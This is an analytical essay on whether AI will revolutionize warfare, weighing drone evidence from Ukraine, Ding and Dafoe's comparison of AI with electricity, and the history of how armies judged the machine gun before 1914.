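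Kuo tested the idea on three pairs of cases. The first compares the British and German armies, which both developed new kinds of armored warfare between the world wars and then fought each other in North Africa. The second compares the US Navy and Air Force, which both prepared for strategic air warfare after 1945 and then fought in Korea. The Air Force had concentrated on long-range nuclear bombing and neglected air combat and support for ground troops, the skills it needed in Korea. The third compares the Pentomic divisions with the design that replaced them.

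Kuo counts Britain's armored doctrine as an innovation that did harm. Advocates of military AI like to cite the tank, and the usual story is that the army that innovated beat the army that did not. Britain innovated as well, and what a force gives up to innovate can matter as much as what it gains.

Three pairs of cases can show that this happens but not how often. Kuo himself says in George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) that questions about readiness and the right weapons have few definitive answers. But his theory gives officials a reason to check where the money for autonomous weapons comes from. If Congress pays for them with new money, the older forces survive and the risk is modest. If the money comes from ammunition, pilot training or armored brigades, the Pentagon is making the kind of trade Kuo warns about.

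### Drones as a test

In *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, Mandle (2025), a fellow at the US Army War College, argues that drones are only an evolution within a longer revolution in information technology. Mandle points out that Ukraine, at war with Russia, could build an estimated four million drones a year and was still running critically short of soldiers. Russia had copied the drones, and both sides had found countermeasures such as jammers, interceptor drones and networks of microphones that detect approaching drones.

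Thomas Greenwood, a retired Marine colonel, reaches a similar verdict on drones and AI in *What Military Revolution?* (Marine Corps Gazette, 2026). He expects both to keep changing how armies fight but doubts that technology alone will win wars. When he wrote, neither side in Ukraine had managed to break through the other's defenses and keep advancing. He cites a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, which found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, steered by pilots watching video from an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets in 2024. The causes included jamming, bad weather, difficult terrain and pilot error.

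Drones can be worth buying even at that failure rate. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) quotes Milley and Schmidt's estimate that a simple drone costs about $500. If between one in five and two in five reach their targets, an army spends $1,250 to $2,500 per arrival. Even if it takes ten arrivals to stop a tank, the drones cost at most $25,000, while Milley and Schmidt value the tank at $10 million.

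Estimates of how much drones destroy also differ widely. Milley and Schmidt say that drones accounted for two-thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed in the war. Mandle reports that first-person-view drones destroy only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles, and that most of their strikes hit vehicles already stopped by mines or missiles. The figures may be compatible, since the first covers only tanks but every type of drone, while the second covers all vehicles but only one type of drone. They may also be based on different rules for whether to credit the mine or the drone when a mine stops a tank and a drone then burns it. Neither figure is enough to show whether drones are revolutionary.

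Mandle and Greenwood both treat the lack of a decisive victory as evidence against a revolution. This test is questionable because a new way of fighting produces a clear winner only while one side lacks it. Once both armies have it, the result may be deadlock, even though an army that ignored it would lose badly.

Wirtz is more cautious than either of them. He applies Colin Gray's 1996 warnings about the revolution in military affairs, including that opponents adapt to whatever worked last time, that technology spreads, and that new capabilities create new weaknesses. A force that depends on information, for example, suffers more when it loses that information. Gray also expected older weapons to stay important and warned against relying on historical analogies. Wirtz concludes that it is probably too early to judge how drones would perform in general. He can imagine a well-equipped army,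 with good jamming and drones that kill other drones, breaking through before the defenders' drones had much effect.

Antonio Salinas and Jason LeVay, who both teach at American military institutions, have argued both sides of this question. In May 2025, they wrote in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones* that drones had started a military revolution. Nine months later, they withdrew the claim in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026). They now think drones did so well because Russia's army could not coordinate its tanks, infantry and aircraft, and so got stuck in fixed positions where drones could hunt it. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they think dominated because states had lost the ability to train good infantry.

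They say they changed their minds more because of reading military history than because of new evidence from Ukraine. Their new theory is also hard to test. It predicts that drones would be a deadly nuisance to an army that moves fast and controls the air, but they note that no large forces with drones have yet fought each other on the move. They also acknowledge that Western analysts, including themselves, may be judging Russia by an outdated idea of good performance.

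A more basic problem with using these drones to judge AI is that most of the evidence concerns aircraft flown by human pilots. Jammed radio links and pilots' mistakes are two of the main reasons they fail, and software that could finish the attack alone would reduce both kinds of failure. Mandle accepts this and makes an exception for full autonomy. Swarms of drones that need no operators would be too fast for human-controlled defenses, and Mandle thinks they would be revolutionary. American policy requires commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so Mandle expects another country or an armed group to have such swarms first.

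AI that runs only on computers does not have to fly or withstand jamming. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects such tools to be easier to build and spread than autonomous drones, but also expects them to run into technical limits and slow-moving institutions.

### Why Amara's law gives no dates

Salinas and LeVay still think an age of drones may come. Many skeptics hold a similar view of AI, and they often cite Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

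According to Lin, people at first see a technology's obvious uses and overlook the difficulties, including the other things it needs to be useful. Later, engineers solve many of those difficulties and unplanned uses appear. The American government funded the network that became the internet so that researchers could log in to distant computers, and email was an afterthought. The internet's place in daily life also depended on cheap personal computers and mobile phones, which no one could have taken for granted when the network began. GPS, the satellite navigation system, also had many early doubters.

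Amara's law is a useful reminder, but an official cannot use it to decide what to do this year. It does not define the short run or specify when overestimation turns into underestimation. The starting point is also unclear. For military AI, it might be the first neural networks, the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2017 or the arrival of chatbots. Any outcome in 2027 will fit the law, because people can say that the short run is continuing if AI disappoints or that the long run has begun if it transforms a war. Lin himself compares the law to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and calls Amara's "fuzzier".

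The pattern also has exceptions in both the long run and the short run. Some technologies never have a large long-run effect, and people tend to forget them. In the short run, Todd's forecasters underestimated AI's abilities but not its effect on the economy, so the pattern may hold for a technology's effects even when it fails for its abilities.

### What the famous cases leave out

People remember the experts who dismissed the aircraft carrier, but rarely those who correctly dismissed a bad idea. This creates a selection effect, a distortion from counting only some cases. The following invented numbers illustrate how large it can be.

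Suppose inventors offer an army 100 innovations, and 10 of them eventually prove transformative. Experts dismiss 5 of those 10 and 80 of the other 90.

| | Proved transformative | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Experts backed it | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

In this example, 5 of the 85 ideas that experts dismissed succeeded, or about 6 percent, compared with 5 of the 15 they backed, or 33 percent. The experts are far from perfect, but an official who has to judge an idea before knowing how it will turn out would do much better by listening to them than by ignoring them. A historian who studies only the 10 successes will find that experts dismissed half of them, and may wrongly conclude that expert doubt is worthless.

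Lists of failures have the same selection problem as lists of successes. Lin and Plummer chose programs that went wrong, so their cases cannot show how often programs go wrong. Greenwood cites six inventions, including the machine gun and the airplane, that Stephen Biddle says military thinkers of the time overestimated. Other writers use the same two weapons as examples of inventions that were foolishly dismissed. Both accounts can be right, since some people expected too much and others too little, and a writer can quote whichever group suits the argument.

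A fairer count starts with a full list of candidate technologies and checks later which ones changed radically. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution did something like this in 2000, when he forecast how fast 29 categories of military technology would change over the next two decades. He expected revolutionary progress in only two, computer hardware and software. O'Hanlon (2018) concluded that he should have added robotics, but found no revolutionary change in the other 26. That makes 3 out of 29, or about 10 percent, although O'Hanlon was grading his own forecast and counting technical progress rather than effects in war.

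The count supports the skeptics' view that revolutions are rare, but it gives little support to their doubts about AI. The three categories that did change dramatically were computer software, computer hardware, and robots, and AI is software that runs on computer hardware and controls robots.

The starting estimate makes a big difference in the invented example too. The experts' doubt lowers the estimated chance of success from 10 percent to 6. If an official had other good reasons to put the chance at 50 percent, doubt from equally reliable experts would lower it only to 36 percent. So the selection effect is a good answer to someone whose only evidence is a few famous mistakes, but not to someone who has separate evidence about AI.

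### What doubt still leaves worth doing

Even a 6 percent chance of transformation may be worth some money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hedge such as an experimental unit costs 1 and missing a transformative innovation costs 30. If the hedge prevents the whole loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of transformation is above 3.3 percent, as it is for the dismissed ideas. Hedging on all 85 would cost 85 and prevent five losses totaling 150.

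The result depends on how well the hedge works. If it prevents only half the loss, the chance has to be above 6.7 percent, and the dismissed ideas no longer justify a hedge. With these numbers, a hedge must prevent at least 57 percent of the loss to be worthwhile. An experimental unit that writes usable doctrine and trains officers might do that, but one that only stages demonstrations probably would not. The loss from missing out also varies by country. If it is 10 instead of 30, perhaps because an ocean gives the country time to catch up, the chance has to be above 10 percent even for a perfect hedge.

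Reorganizing a whole force risks much more. If it costs 15, it is justified only if the chance of transformation is above 50 percent, and Kuo's cases suggest that the true cost includes the old capabilities the force gives up. An official can therefore doubt that AI will transform war and refuse to rebuild the army around it, but still fund serious experiments.

Lin and Plummer both end up close to this position. Lin wants independent reviews of big programs, with money released in stages as the technology is shown to work. He also wants more money for soldiers to try out new equipment in their own units, where failures are cheap. He estimates that less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's $384.3 billion budget for buying and developing weapons in fiscal year 2026 went to such experiments, though there is no detailed breakdown.

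## The case that AI resembles electricity more than any weapon

Some political scientists think AI is more like electricity than like any weapon. In their view, advocates who compare AI with the tank and skeptics who compare it with the railgun are both using the wrong kind of comparison. An experimental unit, though a sensible way to try out a tank or a drone, would have been a poor way to try out electricity.

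In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, called AI "an enabler", closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, submarine or tank. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interviewer later asked him what test result would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon, and he replied that this was "the wrong way to think about it".

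### From factories to armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, turned the comparison into a theory and tested it on the history of electricity. Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe worked on long-term strategy at the AI company DeepMind. They start from the economists' idea of a *general-purpose technology*, which has three marks:

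- It keeps improving for a long time, because a whole field of research grows up around it.
- It becomes pervasive, meaning that many kinds of users apply it to many different purposes. A screw passes only half of this test, since almost every industry uses screws but only to fasten things together.
- It depends heavily on complements, especially changes in other technologies.

The steam engine, electricity and the computer qualify as general-purpose technologies. Aircraft engines have too few uses to qualify, and Ding and Dafoe also class aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons as narrow technologies.

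*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021), an earlier draft of the paper, uses the example of a factory to explain the need for complements. In a steam-powered plant, one central engine turned a system of shafts and belts that drove all the machines. Replacing the engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts saved very little energy. The main gains came only when plants gave each machine its own motor, which allowed them to standardize the flow of work and expand. Electric motors supplied just under 5 percent of the horsepower in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. The full effect on American industrial productivity came in the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

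Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces to follow a similar path. They predict that the military effects of such a technology will be broad, coming from many uses across every service, and delayed, because each use needs new skills, equipment and organization. They also expect some of the effects to be indirect, because the technology makes civilian industry more productive, and industry builds the weapons.

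They also predict that armed forces able to draw on a strong civilian base will benefit most. Civilian uses of a general-purpose technology far outnumber military ones, so civilian firms do most of the work of developing it and train most of the people who understand it. This prediction contradicts a common expectation, which Horowitz had raised as one possibility, that commercial AI would spread quickly to armed forces everywhere and narrow the gaps between them.

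### How electricity entered war

In the late nineteenth century, many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. One writer predicted in 1896 that electric rays of destruction would revolutionize warfare. Richard Gatling, the inventor of the Gatling gun, thought an electrical machine that could kill whole armies would bring peace.

Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, which the French used against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870. It also gave them telephones, radios and electric gun-firing, which let one officer fire all of a warship's heavy guns together. During the First World War, British codebreakers read German diplomatic messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war.

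Lin reports that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, pointed out in a 2024 speech about AI that the most important military use of electricity was not to electrocute enemy troops. Lin traces electricity's military value to devices such as radios, radar, satellites and night-vision goggles, few of which anyone could have foreseen from the first generators.

Even specialists misjudged the military uses of electrical technology. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, did as much as anyone to bring electricity into the US Navy. In 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Russia and Japan were using radio in war by the end of that year.

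This history suggests that incremental changes can add up to a transformative one. The naval historian Arthur Hezlet classed the use of electricity for lighting, firing guns and handling ammunition on warships as minor, each use only slightly better than the alternatives. An expert who called each one incremental would have been right but would have missed their combined effect. Analysts could make the same mistake with AI if they judge target recognition, maintenance and planning software only separately.

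The evidence that electricity affected military power indirectly, through industry, is weaker. Britain had 154 military airplanes at the start of the war in 1914, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end of it. American factories built more than 250,000 planes in the Second World War. Cheap electricity helped, but so did government money, new plants and better production methods, and we can't tell from these totals how much each contributed. Economists also disagree about how much electricity raised productivity outside the United States.

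To measure the delay, Ding and Dafoe traced two electrical innovations through different services:

| Use | First introduced | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain) |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with little success | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric gun-firing in navies | Early 1870s (Britain) | 1914–18 | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
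| Electrically powered machine guns in armies | 1950s (United States) | 1960s | 1960s |

Some of this delay came from people protecting their positions. The US Navy could have adopted radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers feared losing their authority at sea to commanders on land. The machine guns are a less convincing example of slow adoption of electricity, since armies may have waited until the 1950s because they had little need for such a gun.

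The length of the delay also depends on when the transformation counts as complete. Ding and Dafoe treat it as complete once electricity had spread across a wide range of military uses, which they date to the Second World War. That endpoint almost guarantees a long delay. But electricity affected the outcome of wars much earlier. The telegraph helped Prussia mobilize quickly and defeat France in 1870, before factories had electric power. So even if AI takes decades to transform armed forces, a country could still lose a war to an early use of it.

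### Why Britain gained more than Russia

Russia was an early leader in some military uses of electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War of the 1850s, and Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. In 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat by jamming the radios of Japanese battleships.

Ten years later, Russia suffered a disastrous defeat by Germany at Tannenberg, where about 100,000 of its soldiers were captured. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skill to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Ding and Dafoe quote two writers on military communications who blame the defeat largely on "an almost total lack of signal communication". Britain, by contrast, entered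 the war with one of the best military communication systems in the world.

The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this by paying for research, training scientists and subsidizing manufacturers. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off imports, its factories could not replace them. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

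Armed forces in richer countries depended on civilian industry too. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also used direct current in its coastal forts but eventually switched to alternating current because civilian industry had done so and a separate system cost too much.

Russia was generally poorer than Britain, and its officers may have been more resistant to change. To test these explanations, Ding and Dafoe compared the two countries' submarines, a narrow technology that navies adopted in the same period. Poverty or conservatism alone should have held Russia back just as badly in submarines, but it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarines sank eight merchant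 ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 during the war.

This makes general backwardness a less likely explanation, but the comparison is imperfect. The number of sinkings depends on how many submarines and targets were in the area, and a gap in submarines can't be measured on the same scale as a gap in radios. Submarines also ran on electric motors under water. The 2021 draft notes that Russia relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines, and that the war exposed this weakness. So a weak electrical industry held back Russian submarines too, which fits the theory but makes submarines less useful as a control.

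Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case and call their study a "promising building block". The study gives good reason to think that a civilian base matters, but comparing one pair of countries isn't enough to show that the base matters more than doctrine, leadership or money. The computer would be a natural second case, since it has all three marks and armed forces have used it for decades.

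### Whether AI will spread faster

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to breakthroughs in the early 2010s. They calculate that if AI follows the same timeline as electricity, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. They also warn against confusing rapid technical progress with rapid adoption, so AI's recent benchmark gains do not refute their estimate.

Evidence that AI is spreading faster than electricity did is a more direct challenge. In March 2026, Captain Kyle Dotterrer reported for West Point's Modern War Institute that models anyone can download trail the best ones by only about three months. The Pentagon now wants to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, estimates that roughly one person in ten uses large AI models, little more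 than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Ding and Dafoe allowed for this possibility in the 2021 draft of their paper, citing some evidence that each new general-purpose technology takes less time than the last to raise productivity.

However, an organization can get access to a model much faster than it can reorganize around it. Pruet and colleagues suggest that people may now be using AI the way early factory owners used electricity, as a direct substitute for what they had before. The American targeting system Maven looks like an example. According to an official cited by Steckler, image recognition raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler argues that this has not fundamentally changed how America fights.

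But a factory owner gained little by replacing a steam engine with a motor, while Maven's output rose at least fiftyfold in a force that has kept its old way of fighting. Even if faster targeting does not win wars, some uses of AI may therefore have large effects long before the organization adapts.

AI might also shorten the delay by helping to produce its own complements. Unlike a generator, which could not redesign a factory, a language model can write the software that connects it to an older system. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine a more extreme case in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, navies would face a century's worth of progress, and submarines built to stay hidden for decades might no longer be safe.

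Other complements still depend on people, who must grant a model its security clearance and persuade officers to accept a loss of authority. Lin notes that certification, secrecy rules and operational testing delay software updates that companies could otherwise release quickly. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared the problem to sitting down to a feast with your jaw wired shut.

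The explanation for the delay is therefore more convincing than the date. AI need not take four decades, as electricity did, and the delay will probably differ a good deal from one use to another.

### Who has the stronger base

Ding has since extended the argument to whole economies in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview with Wang (2025), he said the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread new technologies most widely, not necessarily those that invented them. He thinks the United States is better placed than China because more of its institutions can train ordinary AI engineers. Many Chinese companies still do not use cloud computing, which makes AI harder for them to adopt. As of April 2025, he thought it was still "very early days" for putting AI to wide use in armed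 forces or the economy.

Dotterrer is less confident about the American lead. The United States has more than 4,000 data centers to China's roughly 400, but China produces nearly twice as many science and engineering PhDs. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. Ding and Dafoe would give the figures on top researchers less weight, since they think a large supply of ordinary engineers matters more. People who accept their theory can therefore still disagree about which country it favors.

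A strong civilian base is also of little use to an armed force that cannot keep skilled people. The US Army sends some of its most academically able officers to study AI, but Dotterrer reports that they are then less likely to be promoted than other officers. Technology companies offer engineers with these skills six- or seven-figure salaries. Fiske made a similar complaint in the 1890s, when most of the Navy's best electricians left for civilian jobs.

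Other writers doubt that the strongest base brings the greatest advantage. Citing the war with Iran, Scharre argues that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the gap between the United States and weaker opponents. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes how Russia added automatic target recognition to a reconnaissance drone that works with its Lancet attack drones. The paper argues that operational constraints can lead to useful innovation by forcing an army to focus on speed and cost.

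Ding and Dafoe can answer that Russia also had isolated successes with electricity before 1914. But anyone could dismiss each new success by a weaker power as isolated, so the theory needs a standard for how many would count against it. A weaker country may also need only one effective weapon to do serious damage, however far behind it is in everything else.

If AI does resemble electricity, governments will also find it harder to limit by treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while competition in AI is over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. An experimental drone unit would test only one of AI's many uses, so a defense ministry would also need engineers, usable data and computing power that every service could share. Ding's later research on military accidents suggests another inexpensive step,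 letting future operators try new software while programmers can still change the design.

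## Was the machine gun really dismissed before 1914?

Writers cite the machine gun both as a weapon that experts foolishly dismissed and as one they overestimated. In the much better-known story of dismissal, European generals watched the gun work for decades, kept their faith in the bayonet and the cavalry charge, and in 1914 sent their infantry to be slaughtered. The story's most famous line is attributed to Douglas Haig, who commanded the British army in France from December 1915. He supposedly called the machine gun "a much over-rated weapon" and thought two were more than enough for a battalion of about 1,000 men.

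*Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun* (Kenda, 2005) defends a more careful version of the claim that the gun was dismissed. It argues that the armies of Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the United States all had reports of what machine guns did in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and that none of them prepared properly for what the guns would do ten years later. Whether such a failure counts as false dismissal depends on exactly what the officers got wrong, because an officer can respect a weapon and still buy too few of them or use them badly.

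### Early guns and a misleading test

The first doubts concerned a gun that did not yet work well. During the American Civil War, three British officers watched a hand-cranked Gatling gun fire at a target 250 yards away and called the results "very bad". They suspected that the ammunition was at fault, since the bullets were too small for the barrels, and doubted that the gun would be much use in open battle. They were right about that version, but by 1871 the British army had begun using a later Gatling with ten barrels.

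France then gave a similar weapon a misleading test in war. Its *mitrailleuse*, or "grapeshot shooter", fired volleys from a gun carriage at about 370 rounds a minute. The French army kept it so secret that the high command did not know how to organize it, according to *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War* (Kenny, 2017). As war with Prussia began in 1870, the army replaced a third of its field artillery batteries with mitrailleuses, which had no more range than a French infantry rifle. Prussian cannon destroyed them from a distance, including one battery that lasted only minutes at the Battle of Spicheren.

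At Gravelotte the French concealed a battery among their infantry, and it helped beat back a Prussian attack with heavy losses. But both countries remembered how the short-range weapon had failed against artillery, and they judged it in general by those failures. Kenda notes that France adopted no standard machine gun until 1899 and made no large purchases until after 1907. The German high command also lost interest until about 1899.

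In 1883 the American inventor Hiram Maxim developed a gun that used the energy of each shot to load and fire the next, so it kept firing while the gunner held the trigger. Paul Cornish of the Imperial War Museum writes in *Machine Gun* (1914-1918-online, 2015) that small, smokeless cartridges greatly increased the military value of such guns from the late 1880s. Maxim still struggled to find buyers, partly because the rival Nordenfelt company, whose hand-cranked gun was inferior, had a much better salesman. The two companies merged in 1888.

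British forces killed massed attackers in large numbers with Maxim guns in colonial wars, most famously at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898. Many British officers concluded that the gun was excellent for the colonies but unsuitable for a war in Europe.

### What South Africa and Manchuria seemed to show

The South African War of 1899–1902 gave the British army its first long test of the Maxim against an enemy with modern weapons. Jones (2009) argues in *The influence of the Boer War* that lessons from the war shaped British tactics until 1914. The army's experience with machine guns was discouraging. Boer riflemen fought from behind cover and rarely offered a dense target, and the guns often jammed. At Modder River in 1899, the Scots Guards pushed their machine guns forward, and Boer pom-poms (small automatic cannon) destroyed them in less than five minutes.

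British officers commonly concluded that the gun was valuable against an enemy who attacked in dense masses, but useful only for defense against one who used cover. That was reasonable given what they had seen. However, an instructor at the army's School of Musketry in Hythe, Kent, blamed the gun's failure on poor tactics, poorly trained crews, unsuitable carriages and a lack of good targets. The army could have fixed all but the last of these. Instead, a committee set up in 1901 to assess machine guns and pom-poms left out the machine guns, and the army had to recall the committee.

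A 1904 trial at the army's musketry school in Bloemfontein gave a better idea of what the gun could do. Two instructors with one Maxim competed for a minute against 42 good riflemen, firing at targets that represented infantry two paces apart. The Maxim did better with half the ammunition. Harlow (2019), in *Si Vis Pacem Para Bellum*, cautions that the targets were 1,000 yards away, while British instructors expected rifle fire to be decisive only within 600 yards. At shorter range the riflemen would probably have done better.

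The Russo-Japanese War began in 1904. In January 1905 a Japanese company of about 200 men attacked a Russian position armed with two Maxims. The Russians waited until the attackers were 300 yards away and then fired about 1,000 rounds in less than two minutes. A German correspondent wrote that the Japanese line "was literally swept away". A British observer reported that at Mukden the Japanese dragged two mountain guns to within close rifle range of the Russians just to silence one machine gun. Japan, which had no machine guns when the war began, had many by the end.

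But Japan also won the war, and its infantry had taken Russian trenches by assault, with enormous casualties. Many European officers concluded that modern weapons had made attacks bloodier but not impossible. Kenny thinks the lesson about firepower is much clearer in hindsight than it was then.

Armies did respond to the Russo-Japanese War by buying machine guns. By Kenda's own figures, Russia had 64 on the eve of the war and 944, in 118 companies of eight, by the end of 1906. This weakens the claim that armies ignored the fighting in Manchuria. They learned that they needed machine guns, but many still believed that determined infantry could get past the enemy's.

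### The trial at Hythe and the request for six guns

Major N. R. McMahon, who joined Hythe in 1905 and became its chief instructor, made the strongest British case for more machine guns. In one trial there, 150 second-class shooters scored more hits than 100 first-class marksmen. McMahon concluded that volume of fire mattered more than accuracy.

The arithmetic makes the result less surprising. A side with 50 percent more men wins if each man scores more than two-thirds as many hits as a marksman on the other side. The trial compared only groups of riflemen, not machine guns, and Harlow reports that officers disputed what it proved. Still, if volume of fire mattered most, a machine gun was an efficient way to provide it. McMahon estimated that one machine gun was worth forty rifles, even when its crew had only two weeks' training.

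McMahon therefore asked for six guns per battalion instead of two, estimating that the four extra guns would add the firepower of 160 riflemen. The General Staff rejected his request.

Historians disagree about why. Sir James Edmonds, who edited the official British history of the war, wrote in a footnote that the government declined the School's request in 1909 for financial reasons, and that the army taught its riflemen to shoot faster as a substitute. Dominick Graham, whose work Kenny follows, thinks the reason was tactical. He found that a War Office finance official had offered more machine guns to Sir William Nicholson, the chief of the General Staff, who refused them.

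Harlow also found a 1908 offer of money, but in that account the head of the army's ordnance branch declined it. In both versions, finance officials offered the money and soldiers refused it, which is hard to reconcile with Edmonds's account. Harlow adds that British training already included rapid rifle fire before 1909, and that the School's annual reports contain no request for more guns. Jones, in *‘Shooting Power’* (2014), attributes the improvement in British shooting to the army's experience of Boer rifle fire.

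Edmonds was partly right, because McMahon did connect the refusal of more machine guns with training in rapid rifle fire. McMahon wrote that, without more guns, the army would have to train every soldier "to become a human machine gun". According to Kenny, McMahon's training brought ordinary infantrymen to an average of 15 aimed shots a minute. Hythe's instructors could fire 30 or more. The refusal probably gave the army another reason to value a skill it was already teaching.

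Harlow seems to go too far in saying that the argument over the refusal hardly matters because British factories could not have made many more guns before 1915. Kenda puts the maximum output of Vickers, the army's supplier, at 11 guns a week when the war began. Britain planned to send six infantry divisions to Europe, with 72 battalions in all. Giving each battalion four more guns would have required 288, or about six months' production at that rate, and the army had five years.

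Harlow's point applies better to McMahon's other proposal. McMahon also wanted each battalion to have eight light machine guns, which soldiers could carry forward in the first wave of an attack. Hardly any such guns existed, and the army had tested 27 designs of automatic rifle by 1914 without finding one entirely satisfactory. The Lewis gun, which eventually filled this role, came on the market only in 1912. An official could reasonably decline to equip the infantry with a weapon that no one could yet supply. However, Kenda reports that when Hythe asked again in 1911, the General Staff refused because it thought light guns were tactically unnecessary.

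### What senior officers said in 1909 and 1910

At a conference of staff officers in January 1910, Brigadier General Lancelot Kiggell answered McMahon's ideas with the reply that historians quote most: "Victory is won actually by the bayonet, or by the fear of it." He argued from recent wars, saying that after South Africa most people had expected firearms alone to decide battles, and that the fighting in Manchuria had proved them wrong. But he mistakenly credited bayonet charges with winning some battles that they had only finished.

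Other senior officers also supported the machine gun. At the 1909 conference, the director of military training called himself "a warm advocate" of using it more. Henry Rawlinson, who later commanded an army on the Somme, predicted that it would be of great importance in war and asked for equipment to fire blanks, so that people would notice the guns on maneuvers. Haig said he had taken "a good deal of interest in machine guns" and complained that ordinary firing ranges gave crews no training for war. In 1910 Edmund Allenby, another future army commander, wrote that the cavalry had "hardly yet made a beginning" with a weapon that had an enormous future.

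Their support for the machine gun had limits, and an officer who believed in his own guns could still underrate the enemy's. Rawlinson valued the gun's noise, which he expected to have an immense effect on morale at a critical moment. In 1904 Haig had scolded a journalist for sneering at the sword and lance, and according to Kenda, Haig saw the fighting in Manchuria as a reason to attack in mass. New infantry regulations in 1911 packed attackers more tightly together, which made them an easier target.

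Despite the praise, the army also gave crews little peacetime practice with the gun. Nicholson allowed each gun 3,500 rounds a year for training and thought that enough, though he knew other powers allowed more. At the 250 rounds a minute that Cornish gives for rapid fire in combat, a crew would use up a year's supply in 14 minutes. Until 1910 the army also kept one of each battalion's two guns in storage for mobilization, so crews could go to war with a gun they had never fired.

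The clearest dismissals came from lower-ranking officers. In 1898, before the Spanish-American War, an American lieutenant named John Henry Parker tried to interest his colonel in machine guns. "I don't believe in it, and I don't feel like hearing it," the colonel answered. On British cavalry maneuvers in 1912, Lieutenant Edward Spears took six Maxims up a hill, fired blanks at a brigade lined up about 1,000 yards away and reported that he had wiped it out. His brigadier accused him of lacking cavalry spirit and made him walk back to barracks. The brigadier may have meant that real cavalry would have charged the guns. People remember stories like these better than conference minutes, which is itself a selection effect.

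Parker talked his way onto a ship to Cuba with Gatling guns. At San Juan Hill, his guns swept the Spanish trenches while American infantry climbed the hill. Theodore Roosevelt, who fought nearby, credited Parker with proving that machine guns were as useful in attack as in defense. As president, Roosevelt asked Congress for a machine gun company in every regiment, but Congress would not pay for the extra officers.

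In Britain, R. V. K. Applin took up similar ideas. His *Machine-Gun Tactics* (1910) defines the weapon by its "light mounting of extreme mobility", unlike the mitrailleuse, which sat on a gun carriage. Applin wanted the army to group its guns under specially trained officers and use them to support attacks by firing over the heads of the infantry. The 1910 conference decided against grouping the guns. Speaking for the general in command at Aldershot, the army's main training base, William Robertson argued that chances to use machine guns were brief and local, so a permanent group would often be in the wrong place. His argument was reasonable for a war of movement, but the army gave up the chance to find out what grouped guns could do.

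### Who said that two were enough?

The remark attributed to Haig comes from *From Chauffeur to Brigadier*, a memoir by Christopher Baker-Carr, who ran the British machine gun school in France early in the war. Baker-Carr wrote that he had asked for four machine guns per battalion instead of two, and that "one army commander," whom he did not name, had called the weapon much overrated and said two per battalion were more than sufficient. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart asked Baker-Carr who the commander was, and named Haig in a 1930 book, two years after Haig's death. When a journalist challenged the claim in 1934, Liddell Hart revealed that his source was Baker-Carr, who said he had taken the words from a minute in his files.

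Repetition then made the remark famous. A reader's letter in The Spectator, *Exorcising the Haig Trauma* (1963), insisted that Haig had written the remark, not just said it, but the letter cited Liddell Hart as its authority and so added no independent evidence.

Kenny found the replies that commanders sent to headquarters in April 1915 in the papers of another machine gun officer, George Lindsay. Haig objected to a proposal to take guns away from battalions and form them into separate companies. He would accept such companies only if more guns became available, because experience had shown that "at least four machine guns are required with each battalion". Horace Smith-Dorrien, who commanded the other British army in France, wrote that "we cannot have too many of them". The only skeptical reply came from a staff colonel who doubted that forming the companies was worth the trouble.

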